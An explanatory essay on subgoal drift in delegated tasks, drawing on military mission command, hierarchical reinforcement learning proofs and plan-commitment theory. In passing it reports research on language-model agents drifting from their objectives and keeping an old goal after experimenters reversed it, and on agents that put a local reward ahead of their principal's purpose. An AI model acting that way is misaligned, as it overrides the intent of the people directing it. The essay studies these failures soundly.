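# Subgoal drift in autonomous agents that replan locally

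## What subgoal drift is and why dividing a task makes it possible

Subgoal drift is a failure of delegated work. Someone divides a large task into parts and gives each part to an agent, which may be a person, a military unit, a robot or a computer program. Conditions then change, and one of the parts stops helping the whole. Its agent continues with it anyway, or changes it on the spot in a way that undermines the purpose of the task, even though the agent may be doing its own part very well.

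Suppose that at midnight a commander orders three autonomous vehicles to hold a bridge until 06:00, so that a relief column can cross the river and reach a besieged town. The vehicles plan their own movements. At 03:00 the commander learns that shellfire has cratered the main road to the bridge, and sends the column to a ford five kilometres upstream, where it will need cover. Nobody tells the vehicles in the rush, and nothing looks different at the bridge.

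Holding the bridge is a *subgoal*, an intermediate result that the commander assigned expecting it to serve a *higher purpose*. The higher purpose is the result that the subgoal should bring about, here getting a column to the far bank, and it belongs to whoever assigned the subgoal. A higher purpose can itself be a subgoal, as getting the column across is for the general who wants the town relieved. *Local replanning* means that an agent changes its own part of a plan without reconsidering the whole or consulting whoever assigned that part. The vehicles do this whenever they shift to a better firing position, and it rarely does harm. *Subgoal drift* means pursuing a subgoal, or a locally revised version of it, after conditions have changed so that it no longer serves the higher purpose.

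The night can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the vehicles hold the bridge until 06:00 as ordered, while the column fords the river without cover and loses half its trucks. This is *persistence*, in which the agent keeps a subgoal after the reason for it has gone. In the second, the vehicles run low on ammunition at 04:00 and, to save what is left, defend the bridge by mining the river road, the enemy's likeliest approach. This would have been sound at 02:00, but the column is now driving along that road to the ford. This is *substitution*, in which the agent changes the subgoal or its method locally and the change harms the higher purpose.

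In both endings the vehicles still hold the bridge at 06:00, so anyone who judged them by the subgoal alone would count the night a success. Neither ending requires a fault in the vehicles. The column suffers the same harm if they work correctly but no message reaches them.

### How a subgoal loses its point

Changed conditions can break the link between a subgoal and its purpose in four ways. The agents may already have achieved the purpose. If the column crosses early, at 02:30, another three and a half hours at the bridge add nothing. The commander may have abandoned the purpose, or events may have made it impossible, as when the town surrenders and the column turns back. There may now be a better way to serve the purpose, as when the column goes to the ford. Or the subgoal may have begun to work against the purpose. Gunfire at the bridge might draw enemy patrols to that stretch of river,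 where they could find the ford.

Delay does more harm in some of these cases than in others. Once the column has crossed or turned back, vehicles that stay put waste fuel and run needless risks, but do no further harm to the purpose. When the ford becomes the better crossing, the vehicles are also missing from where the column needs them. When their gunfire leads patrols to the ford, staying is worse than having no vehicles at all, and they should stop even before anyone has worked out what they should do instead. In *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* (1993), Eric Downes, a Marine Corps reserve captain, covers much of this range by describing a subordinate who realises in battle that the assigned mission "will accomplish nothing, or may even ensure disaster".

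*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, gives a similar list of events that should make a delegator reopen a task already under way. The delegator may change the objective or cancel the task, a resource may fail, or more urgent work may arrive. All of these reach the delegator or a monitoring system first. At the bridge, the commander responded well to the changed road but failed to reopen the vehicles' task along with the column's.

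### What division leaves behind

A commander who led the column and held the bridge in person could hardly make this mistake, because turning towards the ford and giving up the bridge would be a single decision. Dividing the task separates the two. The commander arrives at "hold the bridge until 06:00" by starting from the purpose and assuming that the column will come by the main road and arrive before six. The order often states only the conclusion, and the vehicles then lack both the reason for holding the bridge and the news that the column has turned. They need both, because without the news they will keep holding the bridge, and without the reason they have no basis for connecting the news with it.

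The reasons behind an order can easily get lost as it is passed down. Experienced people overestimate what less experienced people know, so their requests are vague and incomplete. Tomašev and colleagues take this pattern from research on aviation and medicine and expect it among AI agents too. Each further link in the chain adds another chance of loss. Downes describes a weak link in a chain of orders as a place where subordinates learn what to do but not why, and warns that commanders further down must then guess what higher command wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical account of delegation to AI, similarly warns that when a task passes from a user to a supervising agent and on to sub-agents and tools, context may shrink at each step, and success at the local task may damage the user's broader purpose.

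A subordinate could repair some of the loss by asking what an instruction is for, but many do not ask. Organisation theorists explain this with the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberating over them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that present AI systems have a wide one, since a model complies with any instruction that does not conflict with its safety filters or system instructions. When A instructs B and B instructs C, small mismatches of intent then pass down the chain without anyone stopping them.

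Some good practice in dividing tasks does not help with this problem and may make it worse. The DeepMind framework recommends "contract-first decomposition", which means dividing a task until someone can verify each piece, for instance with an automated test. This is a sensible guard against shoddy work, but each check covers only its own piece. An inspector at the bridge can confirm at 06:00 that the vehicles hold it without learning anything about the column. The framework's definition of delegation includes "clarity of intent", but its minimum contents for a task specification (roles, resource limits, reporting frequency and proof of capability) leave out the reason for the task.

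A single agent also divides a long task when it works through it one step at a time, and it can lose track of the overall task while focusing on one step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind current AI assistants: a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, and the agent spends effort on actions that may be reasonable locally but contribute little. In teams of such agents, the equivalent problem is that a member puts its role ahead of the common task.

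### Why agents replan locally all the same

A commander could keep the mines off the river road by forbidding local replanning and having every surprise referred upwards. But this would guarantee persistence whenever the link to the commander failed, and would give up the advantages that lead people to delegate.

One reason to let subordinates make their own decisions is speed. Under the doctrine in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting*, subordinates tell the commander what they have done but do not wait for permission, because waiting would slow the whole force. Another reason is that communications can fail. Downes notes that once a commander has issued an order, contact with subordinates may break completely until the next lull in the fight. Subordinates also see things that their superiors cannot, and a detailed order stops them from using what they see. Lawrence Shattuck, writing in Military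 Review (2000), imagines an enemy commander with ten possible courses of action facing a friendly commander whose superior has left only one. Similar reasons apply to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues consider fixed plans inadequate for long or uncertain tasks, and point out that people who must read long records of an agent's reasoning soon become the bottleneck.

The value of independence depends on the quality of communications. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel describes Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War, which found that junior officers had little scope or need to act alone because radios had improved and commanders led from the front. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent and adherence at 95.

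The best-known way to grant this freedom without losing the purpose is *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Marine Corps divides every mission into a task and an intent and ranks the intent higher, because events can make the task obsolete while the intent lasts longer. Often a single phrase after the task is enough, as in the manual's example of a unit that must control a bridge "in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river". The idea comes from *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", the Prussian and German practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Stahel traces it to a royal order of December 1858 against premature interference by superiors, and finds the word itself only in the 1890s. Martin Sonnenberger, a German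 army officer, starts earlier in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (2013), with the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon in 1806. Commander's intent entered the US Army's main operations manual in 1982. In Military Review, Shattuck complains that the Army adopted the written statement but left out much of the trust and personal acquaintance that had made the German practice work.

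A statement of intent helps only if it contains the purpose. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) lists writing down the task and method instead of the reason as a common fault. Even a well-written statement doesn't settle when a subordinate may depart from the task. According to Sonnenberger, German doctrine allows this after a "fundamental change in the situation", when the mission's preconditions no longer exist, action cannot wait, and the subordinate cannot get a decision from the superior in time. The subordinate must then report the departure as soon as possible and answer for it. To decide whether such a change has occurred, the subordinate asks whether the commander would have given the same mission knowing how things would develop. In the bridge example, the answer at 03:00 is plainly no, but only someone who has heard about the ford can know that.

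People who are free to interpret a purpose may also substitute their own preferences for it. According to Stahel's article, by the Second World War it was not unusual for senior German commanders to follow their own operational preferences and justify this by citing their orders "to destroy the enemy". A purpose that broad rules out almost nothing. Designers of military AI face the same difficulty, because they want agents to adapt their subgoals but need a way to tell when adaptation has gone wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for telling whether an agent is acceptably reprioritising after new intelligence or optimising for a mistaken reading of the commander's intent.

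### Neighbouring failures

Subgoal drift is different from stating a goal badly at the start. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes how French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for every rat's tail in 1902, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. A tail was a poor stand-in for a dead rat from the first day, so the scheme would have failed even if conditions had stayed the same. The order to hold the bridge, by contrast, was right at midnight and would have worked if the main road had stayed open.

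Subgoal drift also differs from incompetence, because vehicles that drift may still achieve their subgoal, whereas vehicles that lose the bridge through bad shooting have failed at it. In an exercise with four US battalions, Shattuck distinguished company commanders with flawed tactical knowledge from those who stuck rigidly to a mission while events nearby endangered the higher goal. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' complaints about AI agents, likewise separates failure to adapt as circumstances change from bad planning and from ignored instructions. Failure to adapt accounts for 0.5 per cent of the reports and ignored instructions for 13 per cent. This is weak evidence that failure to adapt is rare, because users report what they notice, and a subgoal that an agent completes properly after the reason for it has lapsed can easily look like success.

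Two older ideas are closer to subgoal drift. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described *goal displacement*, in which officials who follow rules as a means to an end come to treat following them as the end, and can no longer adjust when circumstances require it. The corresponding term in AI safety is *intrinsification*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, explains it with money, which people first want for what it buys and may later want for its own sake. The paper suggests that an AI system trained by reward could likewise come to seek conditions that had merely accompanied its successes, but it labels this part speculative.

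Goal displacement and intrinsification both change what an agent wants, and either could make it persist. Subgoal drift needs no such change. The vehicles at the bridge can persist because nobody told them about the ford. One radio message might correct them, but it would not correct an official who had come to value the rules for their own sake. Research on language models often uses the wider term *goal drift*, which *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. The term covers agents that yield to outside pressure as well as agents that keep pursuing a finished subgoal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), it also covers models that kept to an old goal after the experimenters had reversed it.

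## What hierarchical reinforcement learning proves about subgoals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which may be negative) and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy yields the largest total reward. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

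Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into subtasks, each with its own policy and subgoal. This gives the problem of the bridge an exact form, with the total reward for the task representing the higher purpose. Researchers can then prove when an agent that pursues its subgoals well also does well at the whole task, and calculate the loss when it does not.

### How MAXQ divides a task

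Thomas Dietterich introduced a method of this type called MAXQ in 1998. The programmer chooses the subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) defines a subtask by a termination condition, a list of permitted actions and a *pseudo-reward*. The termination condition specifies the states in which the subtask is over. The permitted actions may include other subtasks. The pseudo-reward is an artificial score for the state in which the subtask ends, and the agent uses it only while learning. In his experiments, Dietterich usually gave every successful ending a score of 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty, such as −100.

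His main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi must drive to a passenger, pick them up, drive to their destination and drop them off. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives a reward of 20. The whole task, Root, has two subtasks, Get and Put. Both call another subtask, Navigate(t), which drives the taxi to location t.

MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two terms:

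Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

Here i is the task under way, s is the state, and a is the action or subtask that i calls next. V(a,s) is the total reward received while a runs. C(i,s,a), the *completion function*, is the total reward received from the end of a to the end of i. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, each action adds −1 to the reward, and a successful delivery adds 20. Get takes one move and one pick-up, so V(Get,s) is −2. Delivery then takes seven moves and one put-down, so C(Root,s,Get) is 12. The value of calling Get is the sum of the two, 10.

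In this split, the completion term links a subgoal to its purpose. Suppose delivering the passenger will no longer earn anything, but the taxi's estimates haven't been updated. Fetching the passenger still yields −2, so V(Get,s) is as accurate as before. Only the completion term is wrong, because it should have fallen from 12 to −8. An agent can therefore estimate the reward within a subtask perfectly and still be wrong about whether the subtask is worth doing.

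### Two standards for a good policy

A hierarchy rules out some policies, possibly including the best one, so researchers judge a policy against what the hierarchy allows. A *hierarchically optimal* policy collects the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. A *recursively optimal* policy meets a weaker standard, which requires each subtask's policy to be the best one for that subtask, counting its pseudo-reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. What happens after the subtask ends matters only as far as the pseudo-reward reflects it.

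Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm reaches a recursively optimal policy. He deliberately accepts this weaker standard because it allows an agent to solve a subtask without knowing why it was called. In his taxi problem, the agent can learn once how to drive to a location and use the result in both Get and Put, and while driving it can ignore whether it has a passenger. This greatly reduces how much MAXQ must store. If every subtask keeps track of the whole state, MAXQ needs 14,000 numbers for the taxi problem, against 3,000 for a learner with no hierarchy. When subtasks ignored irrelevant parts of the state in a harder version of the problem, MAXQ reached the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps, and the learner without a hierarchy took roughly twice as long to do equally well.

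A rival method by Ron Parr finds hierarchically optimal policies, but its subtasks lose this independence. The best door for a robot to leave a room by depends on where it is going next, so the subtask of leaving the room must keep track of the goal's location, and a solution for one goal can't be reused for another. Dietterich describes the termination condition and pseudo-reward as a barrier between a subtask and its context.

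The barrier only blocks information going from the parent task to the subtask. MAXQ stores two sets of completion values for each subtask. One set includes the pseudo-reward and guides choices inside the subtask. The parent task uses the other set, which leaves out the pseudo-reward, to calculate the subtask's actual value. The parent therefore has accurate information about the subtask, but the subtask has only a score that the programmer wrote. Similarly, a commander might receive full reports from the bridge but send back only "hold until 06:00".

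### The two-room maze

A small maze shows how a policy that meets only the weaker standard can lose reward. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one, receiving a reward of −1 for each move. Two doors connect the rooms. The programmer defines one subtask, Exit, which ends when the robot leaves the left room, and another that takes it to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower, so the doors have values of −2 and −6, respectively.

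Dietterich gives these door values but no starting cell, so this example starts the robot 4 steps from the upper door and 2 from the lower. The trip totals −4 − 2 = −6 by the upper door and −2 − 6 = −8 by the lower. If Exit has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, the robot compares only the −4 and −2 for reaching them, so it takes the lower door and gets a total of −8 instead of −6. Its policy is recursively optimal because it takes the shortest path out of the left room and then the shortest path across the right room. It is not hierarchically optimal because the same two subtasks also permit a better policy, which leaves by the upper door.

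Better pseudo-rewards correct the mistake. With scores of −2 and −6 at the doors, the robot compares −6 with −8 and goes up. More generally, a recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal if the programmer scores every possible ending at its true value to the whole task and lets the subtask use every basic action. But finding those scores means solving much of the problem beforehand. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the subtasks, replacing the guesses with the resulting values, and repeating. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. According to Dietterich, however, solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the undivided problem once.

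In Dietterich's maze, nothing changes after the programmer sets the scores. An extension that is not in his paper brings the example closer to subgoal drift. Suppose an obstacle appears beyond the upper door, out of the robot's sight, and lowers that door's value from −2 to −10. From the same cell, the upper route now totals −14 and the lower route still totals −8. The robot still has its old pseudo-rewards, so it compares −6 with −8 and takes the upper door, which is now the worse route. The cruder robot, with a score of 0 at both doors, would have taken the lower door, though only by luck. The score of −2 was correct when it was set, but the robot never had the facts about the next room that the score was based on, so it cannot tell that they have changed.

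Dietterich suggests an extension that would keep such scores up to date, but reports no test of it. Each time a subtask ends, the agent would move the pseudo-reward for that ending towards the parent task's current estimate of its value. In the altered maze, this would help only after the robot had gone through the upper door and learned what lay behind it, so the first robot to meet the obstacle would do no better than one without the extension.

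A badly chosen termination condition can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, rather than just adding a few moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most cells, so the robot leaves the left room, then the right room, and repeats this forever, completing a subtask each time. This subgoal was wrong from the start, like the reward for rats' tails in Hanoi, so this is not drift. Dietterich fixes the error by counting only arrival at the goal as success, but warns that such errors are hard to avoid in more complex problems.

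### Choosing afresh at every step

Even a hierarchically optimal agent can be slow to adapt, because it runs each subtask it calls to the end. Dietterich built a variant of the taxi problem, the Fickle Taxi, to show this. After the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. The taxi can observe the new destination, but Navigate(t) received its target when the trip began and runs until the taxi reaches it. The taxi therefore drives to the old destination first.

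Dietterich's remedy is to return to the top of the hierarchy after every move. The agent adds up the values along each path from Root down to a basic action, then takes the first action on the best path. If the passenger has named a new destination, Put can call Navigate again with the new target. In the Fickle Taxi experiment, averaged over 100 training runs, agents that replanned after every move reached optimal performance. Agents that ran every subtask to its end did only as well as the best hierarchical policy, which is worse than optimal.

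Dietterich also proves that choosing afresh at each step is never worse than following the original hierarchical policy, provided that the agent has the correct values for that policy. This is because the agent takes the best of all paths through the hierarchy, including the one the original policy would follow, and has another chance to improve at the next step.

The proof does not guarantee any improvement, because the hierarchy may not offer a better choice. If Exit is the only subtask available in the left room of the maze, an agent that chooses afresh from the top will choose Exit again, and the old pseudo-rewards will still shape its route. In a second experiment, the agent steered by landmarks through a maze of 100 cells. Choosing afresh saved about one move per trip on average, and a learner with no hierarchy saved about one more than that.

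The method also requires more learning. An agent that always finishes its subtasks needs top-level values only for the states where subtasks begin and end, but an agent that may switch anywhere needs them everywhere. In the taxi problem, for example, ordinary training gives poor estimates of the value of putting the passenger down except at the four marked locations. Dietterich warns that switching abruptly to choosing again after every move gives bad results after such training, so he made the change gradually. The taxi could at first make 500 moves before control returned to the top, and he cut this number by 10 after each trial until it reached 1. Performance dipped during the change and then recovered. Checking after every move also takes computation, which is an explicit factor in theories of plan commitment.

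### Options and the interruption rule

A closely related result concerns *options*, which are reusable courses of action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option by the states in which it can start, the policy it follows while active, and the probability that it stops in each state. "Drive to the station" could be an option, and a single action is an option that lasts one step.

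An agent with several options needs a higher policy to choose among them. It normally follows the chosen option until that option's own rule ends it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let the agent reconsider before then. Q(s,o) is the value of continuing option o from state s until it ends and then following the higher policy. V(s) is the value of choosing again in s under that policy. The agent leaves option o whenever Q(s,o) is below V(s).

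The theorem guarantees that an agent using this rule does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly better from any state that gives it some chance of reaching a useful interruption. Each interruption replaces a lower expected total reward with a higher one, and the chance to interrupt again later can only add to the gain. The guarantee also holds if the agent interrupts in only some of the states where it could, which helps when it knows the values in only those states.

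The result assumes that the options stay fixed. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues frame the problem as switching among existing controllers, which an engineer may have written or a system may have learned earlier. The rule changes only the point at which a controller stops.

When an agent learns its options as it goes, they can collapse into single steps, leaving it without a useful hierarchy. If the agent's values are correct, it never loses by stopping an option to choose again, so adjusting the stopping rules purely to raise value does little to keep options running. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) describes how Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor added a term for duration to an interruption method in 2014 to keep the resulting options from being too short.

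Long options are worth protecting because they speed up learning and planning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that options can make a standard planning method converge faster, and that the speedup depends partly on how long the options run. But an option that almost never ends is nearly as hard to learn as the whole task.

### Execution loss and policy loss

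*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, Chinese Academy of Sciences, October 2026) separates two ways an agent can lose reward when it runs each subtask to its end. *Execution loss* is the reward it gives up by finishing each subtask instead of choosing again at every step with the same policy. *Policy loss* is the further reward it gives up because its policy is optimal for finishing subtasks rather than for choosing at every step.

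The example is a grid with an obstacle in the middle and a corridor on either side. The agent receives a reward of -1 per move, and each subgoal is a cell exactly five moves from the agent's position when it chooses that subgoal. Each corridor has a place where the agent has a 50% chance of randomly jumping further along.

The best policy for an agent that must finish its subtasks uses the left corridor and takes 12 moves. Half the time, the jump carries this agent one cell beyond its current subgoal. It then walks back to the subgoal before going on, so the jump saves no moves. When the jump happens to an agent that follows the same policy but chooses again at every step, that agent picks a new subgoal ahead and finishes in 10 moves. It averages 11 moves overall, compared with 12 for the first agent, so the execution loss is 1.

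An agent that can choose at every step does better still by going to the right corridor, where the jump covers the whole length, and stepping back and forth at the entrance until the jump happens. This takes 8 moves on average, so the policy loss is 3. If an agent with this policy has to finish its subtasks, it always needs 14 moves. Even when the jump carries it to the far end, it walks back to an unfinished subgoal at the midpoint.

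| Policy | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Best for choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

The −14 shows the risk of designing plans around an agent's ability to adapt. The policy that gives the best result with free reconsideration gives the worst result without it, as could happen if a commander expects to redirect a unit by radio and the radio fails.

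The gains also appeared in less artificial tests. Liu and Jing trained agents to cross a grid of four connected rooms, in twelve versions that varied the number of options and the type and frequency of random moves. Letting the agents choose an option again at every step, without changing what they had learned, shortened the average trip in all twelve. In one version with eight options, where a third of attempted moves sent the agent to a random cell, the average fell from 131 steps to 105. It fell to 69 when the agents' learning also accounted for choosing again at every step. In a robot navigation task, choosing again raised the success rate from 92 to 94 per cent in the ordinary version and from 49 to 72 per cent in a version with added randomness. Choosing again therefore helped most where chance events often made the agent's earlier choice outdated.

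Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training, however, did worse, because constant interruptions kept them from gathering complete experience of their subtasks. Liu and Jing recommend that agents finish their subtasks while collecting experience and choose freely once in use. Dietterich's gradual change in the taxi problem followed much the same logic.

### When reconsidering from above does harm

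Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, an agent never loses by choosing again at every step, as long as its top-level policy was the best for its previous way of acting. For deeper hierarchies, they also require that the top task can directly call every subtask that a lower task can call. They give a counterexample in which this condition fails and reconsidering from above lowers the value of the top task.

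The cause is that tasks in the middle of the hierarchy may have rewards of their own. In a hypothetical delivery firm, head office wants parcels to arrive on time but can instruct only regional managers, who are rewarded for saving fuel. A manager has already sent a driver along the motorway, and finishing that leg is worth 10 to head office. From the driver's present position, however, a slow side road would use less fuel. If head office reopens the decision, the manager will choose the side road, which is worth only 4 to head office. Head office should let the driver finish the motorway leg, because no other manager would do better.

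In this example, reconsideration leads to substitution because the manager, at the middle level, revises the plan by its own standard and harms head office's purpose. Head office could avoid this by instructing the driver directly, which would satisfy Liu and Jing's condition, or by giving the manager a reward that matches its own. Otherwise, the more often the manager reviews the plan, the more chances it has to put fuel before punctuality. The interruption theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an agent that chooses directly among options and judges them all by the same reward.

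### Values that are correct after the change

Every guarantee above depends on comparing values, and the proofs assume that the top-level values are correct. In Dietterich's formal setting, the agent observes the complete state of its environment, and each action leads to outcomes with fixed probabilities. The interruption theorem also assumes that the agent already knows its values. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover an agent still learning online, whose estimates and visited states influence each other.

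The Fickle Taxi met these conditions. The new destination was part of the state, and passengers had changed their minds unpredictably throughout training, so the taxi had learned how to respond.

The obstacle in the altered maze is different, because nothing in the robot's experience reflects it. Suppose leaving by the upper door and leaving by the lower door are two options, and the robot applies the interruption rule at every step. By its old values, continuing to the upper door is worth −6 and switching to the lower is worth −8. It therefore has no reason to interrupt, and it walks into the obstacle despite checking at every step. With correct values, continuing would be worth −14 and switching −8, so the robot would turn round immediately under the same rule.

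The vehicles at the bridge are in the same position if they reconsider every minute using values that the commander worked out at midnight.

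## Theories of when an agent should drop a plan

An agent has limited time to think, and other agents may have arranged their own work around its plan. The proofs in favour of choosing afresh at every step assume that reconsidering a plan takes no time and disrupts no one. Theories of plan commitment take both problems into account and try to specify when an agent should still give up a plan.

The philosopher Michael Bratman made the best-known case for sticking to plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argues first that deliberation takes time. A commander who reopened every decision whenever a report came in would never act on any of them. A settled plan leaves fewer questions to answer. Once the vehicles have decided to hold the bridge, they only have to work out where to stand and when to fire. Bratman also argues that plans help agents coordinate. The column can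 set out for the bridge only if its commander can rely on the vehicles to be there. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) describes Bratman's intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out and, like him, treats them as distinct from beliefs and desires.

Commitment also keeps an agent from considering new intentions that conflict with those it already has. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) lists this among the effects of intentions on practical reasoning. This restriction saves thought, but the vehicles at the bridge would rule out driving to the ford without weighing that option. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a filter that discards options incompatible with current plans. Options that look important enough can override the filter, but this would help the vehicles only if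 they knew why they were holding the bridge.

### A commitment with a reason attached

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned much of Bratman's theory into formal logic. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will not stop wanting p until it believes that p has come true or never can. They call an agent with this kind of commitment fanatical. In a second version, the agent holds p relative to some condition q, which can serve as its reason for pursuing p. It then keeps the goal until it believes that

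- p is true, or
- p can never become true, or
- q is false.

For the vehicles at the bridge, p is "the vehicles have held the bridge until 06:00", and q might be "the column still has to cross by the bridge". At 03:00 the vehicles have not yet achieved p, but they still can. Only q has changed. If the commander radios the news about the ford, vehicles with the third clause may leave. Vehicles without that clause must stay until 06:00, because the news makes p neither true nor impossible. They stay despite receiving the message, unlike the vehicles in the original example, which stayed because no message reached them.

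The protection depends on the choice of q. If q is the higher purpose itself, "the column needs to reach the far bank", it is still true after the column turns towards the ford, so the vehicles stay. They could leave only if the column had crossed or given up. If q is "the commander wants the bridge held", the vehicles wait for the commander to withdraw the order, which the commander forgot to do. To release the vehicles when the column takes the ford, q has to describe the link between the subgoal and the purpose.

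Even a well-chosen q helps only if the agent comes to believe it is false, so vehicles that hear nothing will stay under either version. The clause also permits an agent to drop the goal but doesn't require it to. An agent that believes q is false and keeps the goal anyway still satisfies the definition, which only restricts dropping a goal too early.

Rao and Georgeff classify agents by how readily they give up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while it is still one of the agent's goals. Rao and Georgeff prove that each type eventually achieves what it intends if its beliefs are true and, for the last two types, if the intention stays possible or wanted, respectively. Under these conditions,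 the vehicles are guaranteed to hold the bridge, whatever happens to the column.

They also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It may change its ends, but it does not reconsider a means once it has chosen one. If an agent of this type ran the whole operation, it would keep holding the bridge when the column turned to the ford, because its end, getting the column across, would be unchanged and holding the bridge would still be possible.

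An agent can also drop a goal too readily. In the Little Nell problem, an agent intends to solve a problem, expects to succeed, concludes that the problem no longer exists, and so drops the intention. Vehicles that checked only whether the column was safe could make the same mistake, since the column might be safe only because they were at the bridge. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids this mistake because it can also work out that it may fail if it stops acting on its intentions.

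### Telling the rest of the team

A reason clause is of little use to an agent that never learns the reason no longer holds. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended the theory to teams, whose members must know and care how the whole effort is going. By its definition, a team keeps a joint goal until all its members mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member who privately discovers one of these things may stop pursuing the goal, but is then committed to telling the others. If the bridge were a joint goal of the commander and the vehicles, a commander who diverted the column would have to tell the vehicles.

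Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, used this theory to build STEAM, a system for coordinating agents, after simulated helicopter pilots had failed repeatedly in military exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a pilot destroyed the enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but did not tell the others, so they planned a detour. This is a small case of persistence, because the reason for the detour had already gone. The programmers wrote a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as they added more agents and more complex missions. STEAM replaced many of these rules with a general duty to tell teammates when a joint goal ends. It also weighs the burden and risk of sending each message against the harm of leaving teammates uninformed.

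The duty applies only to agents who share the goal. A staff officer who rerouted the column without knowing that vehicles were waiting for it would have no joint goal with their crews and no reason to call them.

### Plans that store their reasons

The logic does not specify where an agent gets q. One source is planning itself. A planning program describes each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can start, and its *effects*. It usually adds a step because the step's effects supply a precondition for something later in the plan. The program therefore has a reason for each step while it plans, but it loses those reasons if it keeps only the finished list of steps.

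In *A Validation-Structure-Based Theory of Plan Modification and Reuse* (1992), Subbarao Kambhampati and James Hendler proposed storing a plan with its *validation structure*, a record that links each effect to the condition it satisfies. For example, if vehicles defend a bridge so that a column can cross it, one entry would link the defence, whose effect is a safe bridge, to the crossing, which needs one. Such entries are rationales, which record what a step is for. When circumstances change, the program can look for conditions that have lost their support. It can also look for effects that nothing needs any longer and remove the steps that served only to produce them.

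*Details of the CFOR Planner* (Gratch, 2002) describes a similar record in a planner for changing environments, including military ones. The planner keeps a graph of which decisions depend on which others. If it retracts a decision, it also retracts those that depended on it. Suppose the planner decides to send a column over a bridge, and then to post vehicles there because the bridge must be safe for the crossing. If it retracts the crossing, it also retracts the posting.

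Gratch's planner can also attach a "when" condition to a goal. It adds the goal when the condition becomes true and removes it when the condition becomes false. This implements a stronger version of Cohen and Levesque's third clause, because the planner removes the goal automatically. For the bridge, the condition could be that the column's current route crosses it.

Retraction works less well for tasks that have already begun. Gratch keeps these in the plan because a planner cannot undo the past. A task under way ends only when its effects appear or the system carrying it out reports failure. At 03:00 the vehicles have been holding the bridge for three hours, and losing their reason to hold it does not end the task. The planner would need another rule telling it to stop them.

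A planner also has to notice relevant changes, and it cannot watch everything. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (1998), Veloso, Pollack and Cox use the planner's reasons for its decisions to determine what to watch. While planning, their program sets up *rationale-based monitors* on the features of the world that those decisions depend on, including the features that made it reject alternatives. In the bridge example, one monitor would watch the main road. If the commander had first ruled out the ford because the water was too high, another would watch the water level. The monitors on rejected alternatives can detect a better way of achieving the purpose even when every step of the current plan still works.

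Both methods are easiest to use when a single planner holds the whole plan. If an order states the task without the reasons for it, only the commander has the record of those reasons.

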